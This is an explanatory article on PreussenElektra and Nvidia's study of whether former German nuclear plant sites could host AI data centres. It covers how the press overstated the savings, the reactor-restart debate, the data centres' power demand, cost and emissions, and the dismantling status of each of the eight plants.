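# Nvidia and the plan to study former German nuclear plant sites for AI data centres

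## What PreussenElektra and Nvidia announced

On 21 October 2026 PreussenElektra, the company dismantling eight of Germany's nuclear power plants, said that it and the American chip company Nvidia would study whether the plants' sites suit large data centres for artificial intelligence. The companies have not chosen a site or committed any money, and they do not propose to restart the reactors. They are interested in the large industrial plots, the surrounding infrastructure and, above all, the strong connections to the electricity grid.

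### The companies and the terms

PreussenElektra belongs to E.ON, one of Europe's largest energy companies. E.ON makes most of its money from running grids, which accounted for more than 5.3 billion of the 7.1 billion euros it earned before interest, tax and depreciation in the first nine months of 2026. PreussenElektra is what remains of the group's nuclear business, and it now dismantles the reactors it used to run. All eight of its plants have shut down permanently and are at different stages of dismantling. This licensed removal of a reactor and its contaminated parts takes many years.

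Six of the eight plants closed because of a political decision, while the other two, Würgassen and Stade, had closed years earlier for technical and economic reasons. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and within months the German parliament passed a law to speed up the country's exit from nuclear power. The last reactors went off the grid on 15 April 2023, according to EconoTimes' *PreussenElektra and NVIDIA Assess Former German Nuclear Sites for AI Data Centers*. Crews are now demolishing about 30 plants across Germany, according to ServerNews' *Nvidia предложила превратить выведенные из эксплуатации немецкие АЭС в ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report, so PreussenElektra's eight are roughly a quarter of the total. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has ruled out a return to nuclear power, according to DW's *Germany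 won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs and sells these chips, increasingly as complete systems that include the networking between them. It calls an AI data centre an "AI factory", which is a sales metaphor. Markus Hacker, the Nvidia manager who speaks for the company in the October announcement, had already used the term in *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI* for a data centre that Deutsche Telekom was to run for European manufacturers. He quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who thinks every manufacturer needs one factory for its goods and a second for "the intelligence that powers them". Schindera, in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, puts the size of the Telekom data centre at up to 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell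 chips, within a partnership worth one billion euros.

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and it is measured in watts. A boiling kettle uses about 2,000 watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough for 500 kettles at once, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large reactor. In an online retailer's magazine, Hofer (2025) equated a 10 GW plan by Nvidia and the AI company OpenAI with ten nuclear plants and with 4 to 5 million chips. That is 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, counting everything in the building. At that rough ratio, which comes from a different project, the Telekom site would need 20 to 25 MW. Hofer put existing data centres at 50 to 100 MW, which fits ordinary large ones better than the biggest built for AI.

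An AI data centre with a connected load of 500 MW could draw up to that much power from the grid at any moment. (The number is only an example; neither company has named one.) By Hofer's ratio, it would hold 200,000 to 250,000 chips. Running at full load all year, it would use as much electricity as 1.25 million households that each use 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. That is an enormous load for any grid operator, but only half of what one large reactor used to supply, which is why the old sites are appealing. Their suitability depends largely on their grid connection. This term covers the lines, switchgear and transformers that join a site to the grid, as well as the contractual right to use them up to a set power, which a site can lose even if its power lines remain.

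### What the two companies said

World Nuclear News published a detailed English account, *NVIDIA to consider data centres at former German nuclear sites* (2026), six days after the announcement. According to the article, PreussenElektra's strategy is to find new and profitable uses for its old sites, and the work with Nvidia is part of that. PreussenElektra contributes its knowledge of the land, infrastructure and general conditions at each site. Nvidia, as "technology partner", works out what an AI factory requires and which technical layouts might fit. The companies then compare the sites with these requirements because they want to know which locations could be taken further, and under what conditions.

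PreussenElektra describes the review as an open-ended first step. It is meant to cover technical, infrastructural, economic and regulatory prerequisites, which the company does not specify. At a former nuclear site, these would have to include at least how much power the grid can deliver, when the land becomes available, what a building would cost compared with one elsewhere, and which permits and radiation-protection decisions must come first. The company says the review "does not currently entail any concrete investment or location decisions".

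Guido Knott, who chairs PreussenElektra's management board, said that the sites have "valuable industrial infrastructure" and that the two companies would look closely at "whether and how" AI factories could use it. He also hopes for a new economic boost to the regions around the plants.

Hacker made a stronger claim, at least in English. He said that AI factories need a reliable energy supply, suitable sites and high-performance infrastructure, and that "former industrial sites offer ideal conditions for this". He also promised to examine how far PreussenElektra's sites meet the requirements, which suggests that their suitability is not yet established. The word "ideal" should not be given much weight, because the wording varies between reports. In 快科技's *不重启反应堆！英伟达要把核电站改成AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Hacker says that old industrial sites can give the next generation of computing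 a solid foundation. In another Chinese report, *德国普鲁士电力与英伟达合作，评估停运核电站改建AI工厂可行性* (2026) from IT之家 ("IT Home"), Nvidia makes a weaker claim, calling the reuse of industrial land a promising approach for Germany. It describes the review as a test of whether existing sites can make a meaningful contribution under defined technical, economic and energy conditions. These versions may all be loose translations of the same German sentence.

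EconoTimes reported in November that the companies had not disclosed how much grid capacity any site has, how much they might invest, when building could start, who the tenant would be or who would supply the electricity. The lack of grid capacity figures is the most awkward omission, because the grid connection is the proposal's main attraction. PreussenElektra must know, or be able to find out quickly, how much power each plant may still draw. The reason for the omission is not clear from the announcement, but the figures may be commercially sensitive or still under negotiation with the grid operators.

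It is also unclear how many sites the review covers. The announcement refers to PreussenElektra's former plant sites in general, and EconoTimes notes that it does not specify whether all eight are included. 快科技 wrote that the review "very likely" covers all eight, which is a reasonable guess.

### Where the savings came from

Most people probably learned of the story through headlines, several of which went well beyond the facts. Udinmwen's *Nvidia wants to turn old nuclear power plants* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, described the plants becoming "huge AI data centers". The page's title, shown in the browser tab, goes further, claiming that Nvidia "aims to save billions" by building on eight former atomic sites, though it adds that "zero binding deals exist". A day later, Spider's Web published *Zamienią elektrownie jądrowe w centra danych. Cel jest inny, niż myślisz* (2026),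 whose Polish title begins "They will turn nuclear power plants into data centres".

PreussenElektra is tearing down the old nuclear plants, and the study concerns new construction on their sites. Saying that Nvidia plans to "turn" the plants into data centres wrongly suggests that servers would move into the old plants. It also makes the plan look like Nvidia's. Who approached whom is not public, but PreussenElektra made the announcement and has eight sites that need a next use.

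The statement, as World Nuclear News reports it, gives no cost or time figures, and neither Knott nor Hacker claims that building on a former nuclear site would be cheaper or faster than building elsewhere. It says only that power plant sites offer "good prerequisites" for such projects. *PreussenElektra and Nvidia Review Former Nuclear Sites for AI Data Centers* (Mercer, 2026), an early EconoTimes report from 24 October, also mentions no savings at the sites. It does cite a separate Nvidia projection that the company's new Vera Rubin systems could start work within 14 days at a prepared data centre, compared with roughly six months for a conventional installation. That projection covers fitting out a building whose power and cooling are ready, and doesn't include the time a former nuclear site would take to reach that state.

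The earliest clearly dated claims of savings appeared in China on the morning of 26 October. At 09:05 the news service DoNews published *德企拟在退役核电站旧址建AI数据中心* (2026), a short item claiming that the land, grid connection and mature cooling systems of nuclear plants can "significantly" lower the cost of building AI infrastructure. A note under the item states that an AI model generated the text. Fourteen minutes later the portal Sina republished a report by IT之家, whose reporter writes, without citing anyone, that using old nuclear plants can reduce the upfront investment. The two pieces list the same advantages in the same order. Since Sina was only republishing, the IT之家 report may well be the older one and the DoNews item a machine summary of it that added "significantly".

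That afternoon 快科技 argued that using a retired nuclear plant would save time. A new data centre needs a site, industrial zoning, cooling water and a high-voltage connection, all of which are slow to obtain, and a retired plant "happens to come with" them. This is again the reporter's reasoning, not any company's. It is plausible, but it depends on an unfinished demolition site still having everything the working plant had, and on the data centre being able to take it over without new permits.

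On the same day ServerNews wrote that putting data centres on such sites would save on engineering infrastructure, and that the owners could earn extra income from the sites. Its article retells a Bloomberg report of 22 October, headlined "Germany's Idle Nuclear Plants Eye New Life as AI Data Centers", but does not mark which sentences come from Bloomberg. The claim about savings could therefore come from Bloomberg, which would make it four days older than the Chinese items, or it could be the Russian reporter's own. ServerNews also told its readers that the project might never reach construction.

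The "billions" appeared on 29 October in TechRadar's headline, which presents them as Nvidia's aim. No statement by Nvidia or PreussenElektra contains such a sum. By 30 October, Spider's Web, which links to TechRadar, had stated as fact that the arrangement lowers costs and greatly shortens the time needed to open new server halls. It gave no figure or source for either claim. The same article then calls the project purely experimental and says it is hard to speak of specifics, which seems inconsistent with the confident sentence just before.

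Reporting on cooling changed in a similar way. The World Nuclear News version of the statement does not mention cooling, unless "established infrastructure" is meant to include it. IT之家 reports that the cooling systems "may" be reusable, while DoNews lists them without qualification among a nuclear plant's advantages.

As far as the public record shows, the claim that reuse saves money and time comes from the press. It may still be true. A site with spare grid capacity, free land and usable water would probably offer some saving, and the companies presumably expect one, or they would not plan a study. But no one has put a figure on the saving for any of the eight sites, and "billions" comes from a headline.

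### Since October

E.ON's finance chief, Nadia Jakobi, discussed the plan on 11 November during the company's quarterly results call. She called the work "a very first step", according to EconoTimes, which seems to be the only outlet that reported the remark. Jakobi said former plants may offer industrial land, existing infrastructure and large grid connections, but each site would need its own assessment. She hoped the sites would become available soon but gave no date.

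That last hope implies that the sites are not available yet. News searches up to early December 2026 found no shortlist, named site, timetable, or date by which the companies would report a result. A council or local newspaper near one of the plants may have more information.

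## Site reuse, reactor restart and the source of the electricity

"Converting" a nuclear plant for AI can mean four different projects. A developer can take over the land and grid connection and put up new buildings. It can instead fill some of the old buildings, such as the turbine hall, with computers. The plant's operator can restart the reactor and sell the electricity to a data centre somewhere else. Or a company can build a data centre beside a reactor that still runs and buy electricity from the plant.

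American companies have pursued both kinds of project that need a working reactor. Constellation Energy announced in 2024 that it would restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft, according to S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024). That year, Amazon bought a data centre campus next to Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already operating.

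The German study is about reusing the sites' land and grid connections and constructing new buildings there, though the companies might keep one or two useful outbuildings. A headline for Udinmwen's article describes Nvidia as drawing "the line" at restarting the plants, but that isn't Nvidia's choice, because it neither owns the reactors nor holds a licence to run one.

A site without a reactor has no power source of its own, and developers elsewhere have had to supply one. The Trump administration wants large data centre campuses, powered by new gas-fired power stations, on several American Cold War nuclear sites. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) puts the gas plants for one such project at 9.2 GW. At Biblis, a former nuclear site in Hesse owned by the energy company RWE, there is a plan for a laser-based fusion plant by 2035, according to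 World Nuclear News, although nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion. PreussenElektra and Nvidia have not announced any generation, so their data centre would presumably run on the public grid.

### The argument for restarting reactors

In March 2025 the nuclear industry association Kerntechnik Deutschland (KernD) called for closed reactors to be restarted, claiming that up to six could run again within three to five years, at a cost of 1 to 3 billion euros each, depending on how far dismantling had gone. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors* doesn't name the six, but they are presumably the last six to close. Brokdorf, Grohnde and Gundremmingen C stopped at the end of 2021, and Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 in April 2023. Brokdorf, Grohnde and Isar 2 belong to PreussenElektra, so the restart campaign and the Nvidia study partly concern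 the same sites.

The repairs look cheap if KernD's estimate of 1 to 3 billion euros is right. Isar 2 produced about 11 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 11 billion kilowatt-hours, in a typical year. Over 20 more years at that rate, the repairs would cost between 0.5 and 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, before interest, fuel and staff. But KernD is an association whose members include the reactor builders Framatome and Westinghouse, which could get some of the work.

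In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers made a similar case in a letter to Merz, economics minister Katherina Reiche and the leader of the conservatives in parliament. The signatories included former heads of the Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg plants and a man from Brokdorf. They argued that the knowledge and the fuel supply still exist because reactors of German or similar design still run in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Brazil. They asked the government to suspend dismantling at suitable sites, amend the Atomic Energy Act, simplify licensing and create incentives for investors, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

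The signatories cited as technical support a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concludes that up to 14 reactors could return. That is much harder to believe than KernD's figure of six. Germany has closed 17 reactors since the Fukushima accident, eight of them in 2011, so at least five of the 14 must have stopped about fifteen years ago. The Radiant report acknowledges that delay causes further damage, and it assumes that dismantling will stop and preparations will begin in January 2027. By early December 2026 the government had not ordered a halt to dismantling.

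### Why the operators refuse

RWE and E.ON, which would have to do the work of restarting reactors, don't want to do it. In November 2024 RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, told analysts that the case for extending the life of a running plant was clear, "but we have passed that point in Germany". He thought Three Mile Island was easier to revive because its owner had mothballed it, whereas the German plants were already being decommissioned. To restart a plant, RWE would need federal and state permits, approval from the regulator, and help with training staff. A day later E.ON's finance chief, Nadia Jakobi, told analysts that there was no economically sensible way to bring the plants back, and declined to say what would change that.

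Krebber seems to have worried mainly about politics. He said reviving a plant would probably take three or four years, so the reactor would start up under the next government, which might close it again. RWE would therefore want a long-term contract for the electricity. He called a restart unlikely but "not impossible".

Krebber's estimate of the time needed is close to KernD's. They disagree more about who should carry the risk. KernD presents a restart as a sound investment once the government has created the framework, while Krebber wanted a guarantee that would survive a change of government. Such a guarantee would cost taxpayers or electricity customers money, and KernD's figure of 1 to 3 billion euros for the investment in each plant may not include that cost.

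The former managers accept that the operators have no interest. They blame this on the legal separation of power grids from power generation, apparently because a company that runs a reactor gains nothing when the reactor lowers grid costs. They say other investors would come forward if nuclear law did not stand in the way. This is possible, but World Nuclear News names no such investor in its account of the letter.

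Guido Knott, who runs PreussenElektra, called the closure of the last three reactors a "Riesenfehler" (huge mistake) in December 2026, according to *Eon-Atomchef kritisiert Habecks Atom-Eingeständnis* (2026). One can hold that view and still think a restart makes no business sense, because keeping a working reactor open is a much smaller job than rebuilding one after years of dismantling.

### What the law and the dismantling allow

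No German reactor could legally produce electricity today. The Atomic Energy Act has ruled out licences for new commercial reactors since 2002, and it sets the date on which each existing reactor lost its right to operate. Restarting one would require parliament to change the Act and a regulator to then approve the rebuilt plant. The Act also obliges operators to dismantle closed plants without delay, so an operator could not pause demolition while waiting for a government that supports a restart. Even the modest first step in the managers' letter therefore probably requires new legislation.

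Merz doesn't have the votes for that. His conservatives, the CDU and CSU, won 208 of the 630 seats in February 2025, 108 short of a majority. Their coalition partner, the Social Democrats, rejects nuclear power. Environment minister Carsten Schneider, a Social Democrat, argues that a risky technology which still depends on state support after three-quarters of a century has had its chance. According to DW, a reversal would need votes from the far-right AfD, and Merz has said he won't work with that party.

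The conservatives, then in opposition, called the last closures an "ideologically driven mistake" in a November 2024 position paper and asked for experts to examine a restart. In March 2026 Merz said the decision could not be reversed. "I regret this," he added, "but it is the way it is."

The physical work goes on in the meantime. RWE blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025, at one of the six reactors that KernD presumably had in mind. An engineer can replace a cooling tower, but each such loss pushes the bill towards the upper end of KernD's range or beyond it. (The state of PreussenElektra's own plants varies a good deal.)

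In November 2026 the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a stronger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). A restart would need a different majority in parliament and a willing operator, neither of which currently exists.

### How much electricity a data centre would use

The imagined AI data centre with a connected load of 500 MW would not run flat out all year. Chips sit idle between jobs, and crews take equipment down for repairs. If it uses 80% of its connected load on average, which is a plausible figure for a busy site, the yearly consumption is:

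500 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 3,504,000 MWh, or about 3.5 TWh.

That is a little under a third of Isar 2's typical annual output and about 0.75% of Germany's electricity consumption, which was roughly 465 TWh in 2024.

The example building would use less than 1% of Germany's electricity, but it is large for the German AI industry. The digital industry association Bitkom puts Germany's AI data centres at hardly more than 0.5 GW in total and expects 2 GW by 2030, according to Ernicke, in *Milliardenprojekt* (2026). One building of this size would roughly double the present total. Eight, which nobody has proposed, would use 28 TWh a year, or 6% of the country's consumption.

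A data centre at a former nuclear plant would draw power at a site that used to supply it. Until April 2023, Isar 2 supplied the surrounding region with about 11 TWh a year. A 500 MW data centre there would use 3.5 TWh a year. Together, the reactor's closure and the data centre would leave the region's yearly balance 14.5 TWh worse. Three-quarters of that change has already happened because the reactor is off, regardless of whether a data centre is built. The local grid may not be able to deliver the remaining quarter, because lines that carried power away from a plant do not necessarily have room to bring the same amount back.

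### Where the power would come from

Grid electricity comes from a mix of sources, and no customer can draw only the part generated by wind farms. In 2024 about three-fifths of German generation was renewable, including close to a third from wind. Coal provided a little over a fifth and gas around a sixth. Germany generated no nuclear power that year but imported some.

The Federal Environment Agency estimates that producing a kilowatt-hour in Germany released about 363 grams of carbon dioxide on average that year. At this rate, the 500 MW data centre in the example would cause roughly 1.3 million tonnes of emissions a year. In France, where most electricity is nuclear and the average was about 22 grams, the same data centre would cause under 0.1 million tonnes.

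The average is only a rough guide to the effect of one new customer. Wind and solar farms already produce all they can in most hours, so additional demand often means that a gas or coal plant generates more. An efficient gas plant releases about as much per kilowatt-hour as the German average, and a lignite plant about three times as much. But the EU caps the total emissions of its power stations and large factories and makes them buy permits, so in the long run the extra demand may partly raise permit prices and push others to cut their emissions. The figure of 1.3 million tonnes therefore indicates only the order of magnitude.

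The electricity mix may be getting dirtier for now. In November 2026 Reiche planned to bring coal and oil plants back from the reserve temporarily, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026).

A data centre operator can still buy renewable power by contract. The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, as parliament passed it, requires large data centres to cover all their consumption with renewable electricity from January 2027. The operator has to buy as much renewable power over the year as it uses, but its purchases need not match its consumption hour by hour. To cover 3.5 TWh, it could contract for the output of about 230 onshore wind turbines of 6 MW each, assuming that each turbine produces the equivalent of 2,500 hours at full power a year. On a windless winter evening, the data centre would still run largely on coal, gas and imported power. A working reactor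 next door would have avoided much of this problem, which helps explain why American technology companies have been willing to pay for one.

### What the electricity would cost

German customers of this size negotiate their own electricity contracts, so there is no public price list. Adding up the parts of the bill gives a reasonable estimate of the price. The wholesale price below is the 2025 average on the day-ahead market, where traders buy power for the following day. The levies are for 2026, and the grid fee is a rough estimate.

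| Part of the bill | Cents per kWh | Cost of 3.5 TWh, million euros | Possible relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale electricity | 8.9 | 312 | State-supported industrial price, for listed industries only |
| Electricity tax | 2.05 | 72 | Rate of 0.05 cents, mainly for manufacturers |
| Levies for offshore grid links and for combined heat and power | about 1.4 | about 49 | Lower rates for listed electricity-intensive industries |
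| Grid fee | 0.2 to 2 | 7 to 70 | Discount of up to 80% or more for steady use |

The total is between 12.5 and 14.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 440 to 500 million euros a year. A discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour would save 35 million euros a year.

Data centres do not qualify for most of the electricity cost relief that German industry receives. The law does not count them as manufacturing, so they pay the full electricity tax. As a result, the example data centre pays about 70 million euros more a year than a factory with the same consumption. The industrial electricity price, a scheme for 2026 to 2028, aims to give industries that might otherwise move abroad a price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for half of a company's consumption. The government's plan in late 2025 did not include data centres.

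Data centres can get the discount on grid fees, at least for now. A customer qualifies if its yearly consumption equals at least 7,000 hours at its own peak load. At 80% average use, the 500 MW example would narrowly qualify, with 7,008 hours. The margin would be wider if the data centre's actual peak stayed below its connected load. Germany's grid regulator wants to replace this rule because it rewards customers for drawing the same amount at all times, even when power is scarce, so an investor planning for 2030 or later can't rely on the discount.

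Power would cost the same at a former nuclear site as at any other German site with the same kind of grid connection. Germany is a single price zone, so wholesale power costs the same at Brokdorf on the coast as at Isar 2 in Bavaria, and the four transmission operators have charged a uniform fee across the country since 2023. A former nuclear site might, however, save money on building the connection.

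The data centre would probably have little effect on other customers' electricity prices. Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister at the time of the last closures, has estimated that keeping the last three reactors open would have lowered prices by a low single-digit percentage. He gave the figure in a podcast interview, according to Faktenfackel's *NIUS* (2026), a fact-check of the press coverage. Those reactors together produced around nine times what the 500 MW example would use, so on that basis one data centre would raise prices by well under 1%. The comparison is crude, and Habeck has an obvious interest in a low number, but the effect would still be small even if it were three times as large.

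### OpenAI's plan for a German data centre

A story from July 2026 suggests how much German power prices matter to AI companies, though less clearly than one might expect. The newspaper Handelsblatt, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had talked with the German government for months about a data centre of up to 1 GW. According to Ernicke's summary of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the idea to Merz and two of his ministers, and a first exchange took place on 24 September 2025. The site would have been near the French border and run on French nuclear power, because electricity in Germany is expensive. Estimates put the cost of a data centre that size at tens of billions of dollars.

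According to the report, OpenAI chose the border region and wanted French power because German electricity prices were high. The report gives a different reason for the lack of progress. The government was open to the plan at first, but people in government circles said that technical and organisational details were missing and that serious planning at working level never began. They have a motive to say this, since it puts the blame on OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment on the talks, and the project is on hold.

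The company was more direct in Britain, where it paused its Stargate UK data centre in 2026 and cited high energy costs and regulatory hurdles, according to Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations* (2026).

It is also unclear how a data centre on German soil would have got French prices. France and Germany are separate price zones, so power bought in France normally becomes more expensive when it crosses a congested border. A private line from a French plant might avoid this, but Ernicke does not mention one. PreussenElektra could hardly copy the idea anyway, because none of its plants is near France.

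As of August, OpenAI was still trying to work out how to build data centres in Germany, Altman told Handelsblatt in an interview summarised in Ernicke's *Deutschland-Ausbau* (2026). He said he hoped the country would provide the necessary resources, but didn't say which resources he meant.

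## The eight plants and when their land becomes free

PreussenElektra's eight plants stand on seven sites, because Isar 1 and Isar 2 share one in Lower Bavaria. A World Nuclear News photo caption refers to "eight nuclear sites", but that is the number of reactors. The company aims to finish dismantling all eight plants by 2040, which is too late for running AI chips this decade. But a data centre doesn't need the ground under the reactor, and other parts of a site can become available much earlier.

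### How a reactor site becomes industrial land

Spent fuel gives off heat for years after a shutdown, so the operator first moves it from the reactor into a deep pool of water inside the plant. Once the fuel has cooled enough, crews load it into CASTOR casks, iron containers that weigh more than 100 tonnes when full, and take them to an interim storage facility, usually on the same site. Nearly all the radioactivity leaves the reactor building with the fuel. Removing 694 fuel assemblies from the reactor building at Grohnde in Lower Saxony took until April 2026, more than four years after the reactor stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *Permit issued for second phase of Grohnde dismantling work*.

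The operator also needs a licence under section 7(3) of the Atomic Energy Act before it can dismantle the plant. According to PreussenElektra's *Kurzbeschreibung Stilllegung und Abbau Kernkraftwerk Grohnde* (2021), the responsible state ministry decides, and every federal, state and local authority whose work the project affects takes part. Citizens can also object. PreussenElektra applied for Grohnde's first licence in October 2017, four years before the shutdown, and received it in December 2023.

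The most complete public record is an annual survey by Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety. The latest edition, *Statusbericht Kernenergie in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2025* (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), describes every German plant as it stood at the end of 2025. Some of the licensing histories are long. Austria asked to take part in the procedure for Isar 2, and the documents went on display there in the autumn of 2021. At Isar 1, the environmental group BUND Naturschutz sued over the first licence in February 2017 and finally lost in January 2021.

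At its newer plants, PreussenElektra has split dismantling between two licences. The first covers pipes, pumps and other equipment, and the second covers the reactor vessel and the biological shield, the thick concrete wall around it. Work under the first licence can start while fuel is still in the pool, as it did at Isar 2.

Crews shut off each system before they remove it. They disconnect the power, cut the cables, drain the water and oil, separate the system from the rest of the plant and label it, according to *Informationen zum Rückbau* (2023), from Bavaria's environment ministry. The ministry lists the transformers for a plant's own supply and the lines leading out from its generator among the systems already shut off. Some of the electrical equipment inside a plant therefore goes out of service early, whatever happens to the switchyard outside.

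Whether crews can clean radioactive material depends on how it became radioactive. Contamination is radioactive dirt on a surface, which crews can often wash, blast or scrape off. Activation happens when neutrons from the reactor change atoms inside the steel or concrete, and cleaning can't remove it. The most activated parts, in and around the reactor vessel, go into storage as radioactive waste. Most of the plant, by weight, can leave as ordinary scrap and rubble.

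When a room is empty, crews clean its walls and floor and measure their radioactivity. If the readings are low enough, the authority grants clearance, the official decision that material, a building or land no longer needs radiation-protection control. Unexpected contamination at this stage can be expensive. At Stade, near Hamburg, crews found contamination under the reactor's steel containment in January 2014, probably from its operating years. They had expected to measure the concrete and have it cleared in place, but had to break it out instead.

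Once every building and piece of ground has passed, the Atomic Energy Act no longer applies to the site, and any remaining demolition is ordinary building work.

### The clearance criterion

Material or land can be cleared only if it would expose a member of the public to no more than a dose in the range of 10 microsieverts a year. The sievert measures radiation by its likely harm to the body, and a microsievert is a millionth of a sievert. The average person in Germany receives about 2,100 microsieverts a year from natural sources such as radon gas, rock, food and cosmic rays, so the clearance criterion is about what nature delivers in 42 hours. The natural dose ranges from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 microsieverts a year depending on where and how people live, so moving house can easily change a person's annual dose by more than 10 microsieverts.

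Nobody could measure an extra 10 microsieverts a year against that background. The Radiation Protection Ordinance therefore converts the dose into a limit for each radioactive substance, using models of how people might come into contact with it, for instance by breathing dust. For the unrestricted release of solid material, the limit is 0.1 becquerels per gram for cobalt-60, which is typical of activated steel, and the same for caesium-137, which comes from fuel. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second. Where material contains several substances, inspectors divide each measured concentration C by its limit L and add up the results:

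C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

A batch with 0.04 becquerels per gram of cobalt-60 and 0.05 of caesium-137 scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and passes. The ordinance sets separate limits for land, buildings that will be reused and buildings that will be demolished.

Some doctors object to the whole approach. The German Medical Assembly warned in 2017 against playing down the risks of slightly radioactive rubble, because no dose is known to be harmless. Radiation protection experts usually assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert, even at low doses, which makes the risk from 10 microsieverts about one in two million. That seems a very small risk to base a policy on. The doctors were mainly worried about rubble going to landfills and recycling plants, where people can't easily tell what they are handling, so their objection has little bearing on people working in a data centre on cleared ground.

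### Land that can become free early

Radiation rules divide a plant into zones. A person could receive more than 6 millisieverts a year in the controlled area, and more than 1 millisievert in the supervised area around it. The controlled area includes the reactor building and the rooms for handling waste. At Isar 1 and Würgassen it also included the turbine hall, because their type of reactor sends steam straight to the turbines. The other six plants have a second water circuit, which normally keeps the turbine hall free of radioactive contamination.

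Offices, workshops, cooling towers and car parks lie outside the controlled area, often next to fields that the operator holds in reserve. Much of this land never came into contact with radioactive material, so the authorities allow a simpler procedure than clearance, called *Herausgabe* ("handing over"). The operator uses the plant's history and some check measurements to show that nothing radioactive got there. RWE's land under the demolished cooling towers at Biblis is to leave nuclear supervision this way. Early releases at Mülheim-Kärlich, another RWE plant, have shrunk the nuclear site to 6 hectares while dismantling continues.

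PreussenElektra has comparable land at Grafenrheinfeld in northern Bavaria, where it blew up the cooling towers in August 2024. A switchyard may not need a release if it belongs to the grid operator and was never part of the licensed plant. A car park or a field outside the fence may not need one either.

However, the demolition needs a lot of room. Crews have to sort, cut, measure and store many thousands of tonnes of material, and PreussenElektra has built a waste treatment centre at Grohnde for this. A plot beside the reactor building that looks free on a map may be full of containers for the next ten years. A developer would need a plan of each site showing which areas the demolition crews will use and until when, and PreussenElektra hasn't published one.

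E.ON's Nadia Jakobi was probably thinking of early release when she hoped that the sites would become available soon, because that hope is hard to reconcile with the dates for complete dismantling.

### The state of each plant

The table gives gross output, which includes the electricity a plant used for its own pumps and other equipment. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also lists the net output that reached the grid, which was 70 MW lower at each of Brokdorf, Grafenrheinfeld and Grohnde. The owners listed are those at the time of closure. The target date for finishing dismantling is 2040 unless the table gives another date.

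| Plant and gross output | Closed | Owners | Dismantling stage | Radioactive waste on site | Other plans for the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Würgassen, 670 MW | 1994 | PreussenElektra | Nuclear dismantling finished 2014; grounds cleared 2017, controlled-area buildings 2024 | Low- and intermediate-level waste | None known; a federal waste logistics centre fell through in 2023 |
| Stade, 672 MW | November 2003 | PreussenElektra 66.7%, Vattenfall 33.3% | Equipment gone from controlled area; application made to clear its buildings for demolition | Low- and intermediate-level waste | None known |
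| Unterweser, 1,410 MW | March 2011 | PreussenElektra | Reactor vessel and shield gone; cleaning of buildings in preparation | Spent fuel; low- and intermediate-level waste | None known |
| Isar 1, 912 MW | March 2011 | PreussenElektra | Reactor vessel cut up | Shared with Isar 2 | See Isar 2 |
| Grafenrheinfeld, 1,345 MW | June 2015 | PreussenElektra | Cutting of reactor vessel under way; cooling towers gone | Spent fuel; low- and intermediate-level waste | None known |
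| Brokdorf, 1,480 MW | December 2021 | PreussenElektra 80%, Vattenfall 20% | Early stage; no fuel in the plant since February 2026; second licence applied for in 2024 | Spent fuel; permit for reprocessing waste from Britain | Battery of up to 800 MW |
| Grohnde, 1,430 MW | December 2021 | PreussenElektra 83.3%, Stadtwerke Bielefeld 16.7% | Both licences granted; no fuel in the plant since April 2026; end due 2039 | Spent fuel; hall for other waste begun in 2024 | Battery, solar park, substation |
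| Isar 2, 1,485 MW | April 2023 | PreussenElektra 75%, Stadtwerke München 25% | Early stage; fuel still in the pool at the end of 2025; second licence applied for in 2024 | Spent fuel; reprocessing waste from Britain; hall for other waste | One doubtful report of an RWE project |

The minority owners could complicate a deal. Munich's municipal utility held a quarter of Isar 2 until the plant shut down, according to *Das Kernkraftwerk Isar 2* (2023), an article in the nuclear industry's journal atw. *Grohnde nuclear power plant (KWG)*, a page on a German nuclear safety portal, lists Bielefeld's municipal utility as a co-owner of Grohnde. An older encyclopedia entry, *Brokdorf Nuclear Power Plant*, lists Vattenfall as a co-owner of Brokdorf, but its share may have changed hands since. There are no public contracts showing whether these shares include the land and give their holders a say in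 its later use.

Würgassen and Stade are the furthest along. They have no spent fuel left because they closed early enough to send it to France for reprocessing, which separates usable uranium and plutonium from the waste. Stade's last fuel left at the end of April 2005, two months before Germany banned such shipments. Both plants are less than half the size of Isar 2, so the sites closest to release probably don't have the strongest grid connections.

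Even Würgassen still has buildings and radioactive waste on it. Its controlled-area buildings received clearance in December 2024, thirty years after the shutdown, but one building in the same complex still holds low- and intermediate-level waste. PreussenElektra has to empty it before demolishing the whole complex together. A second store on the site is full. The waste is meant for the Konrad repository, which Germany is still building in a former iron mine near Salzgitter. PreussenElektra has also asked to leave concrete in the ground from two metres below the surface, which a firm digging deep foundations would have to plan around.

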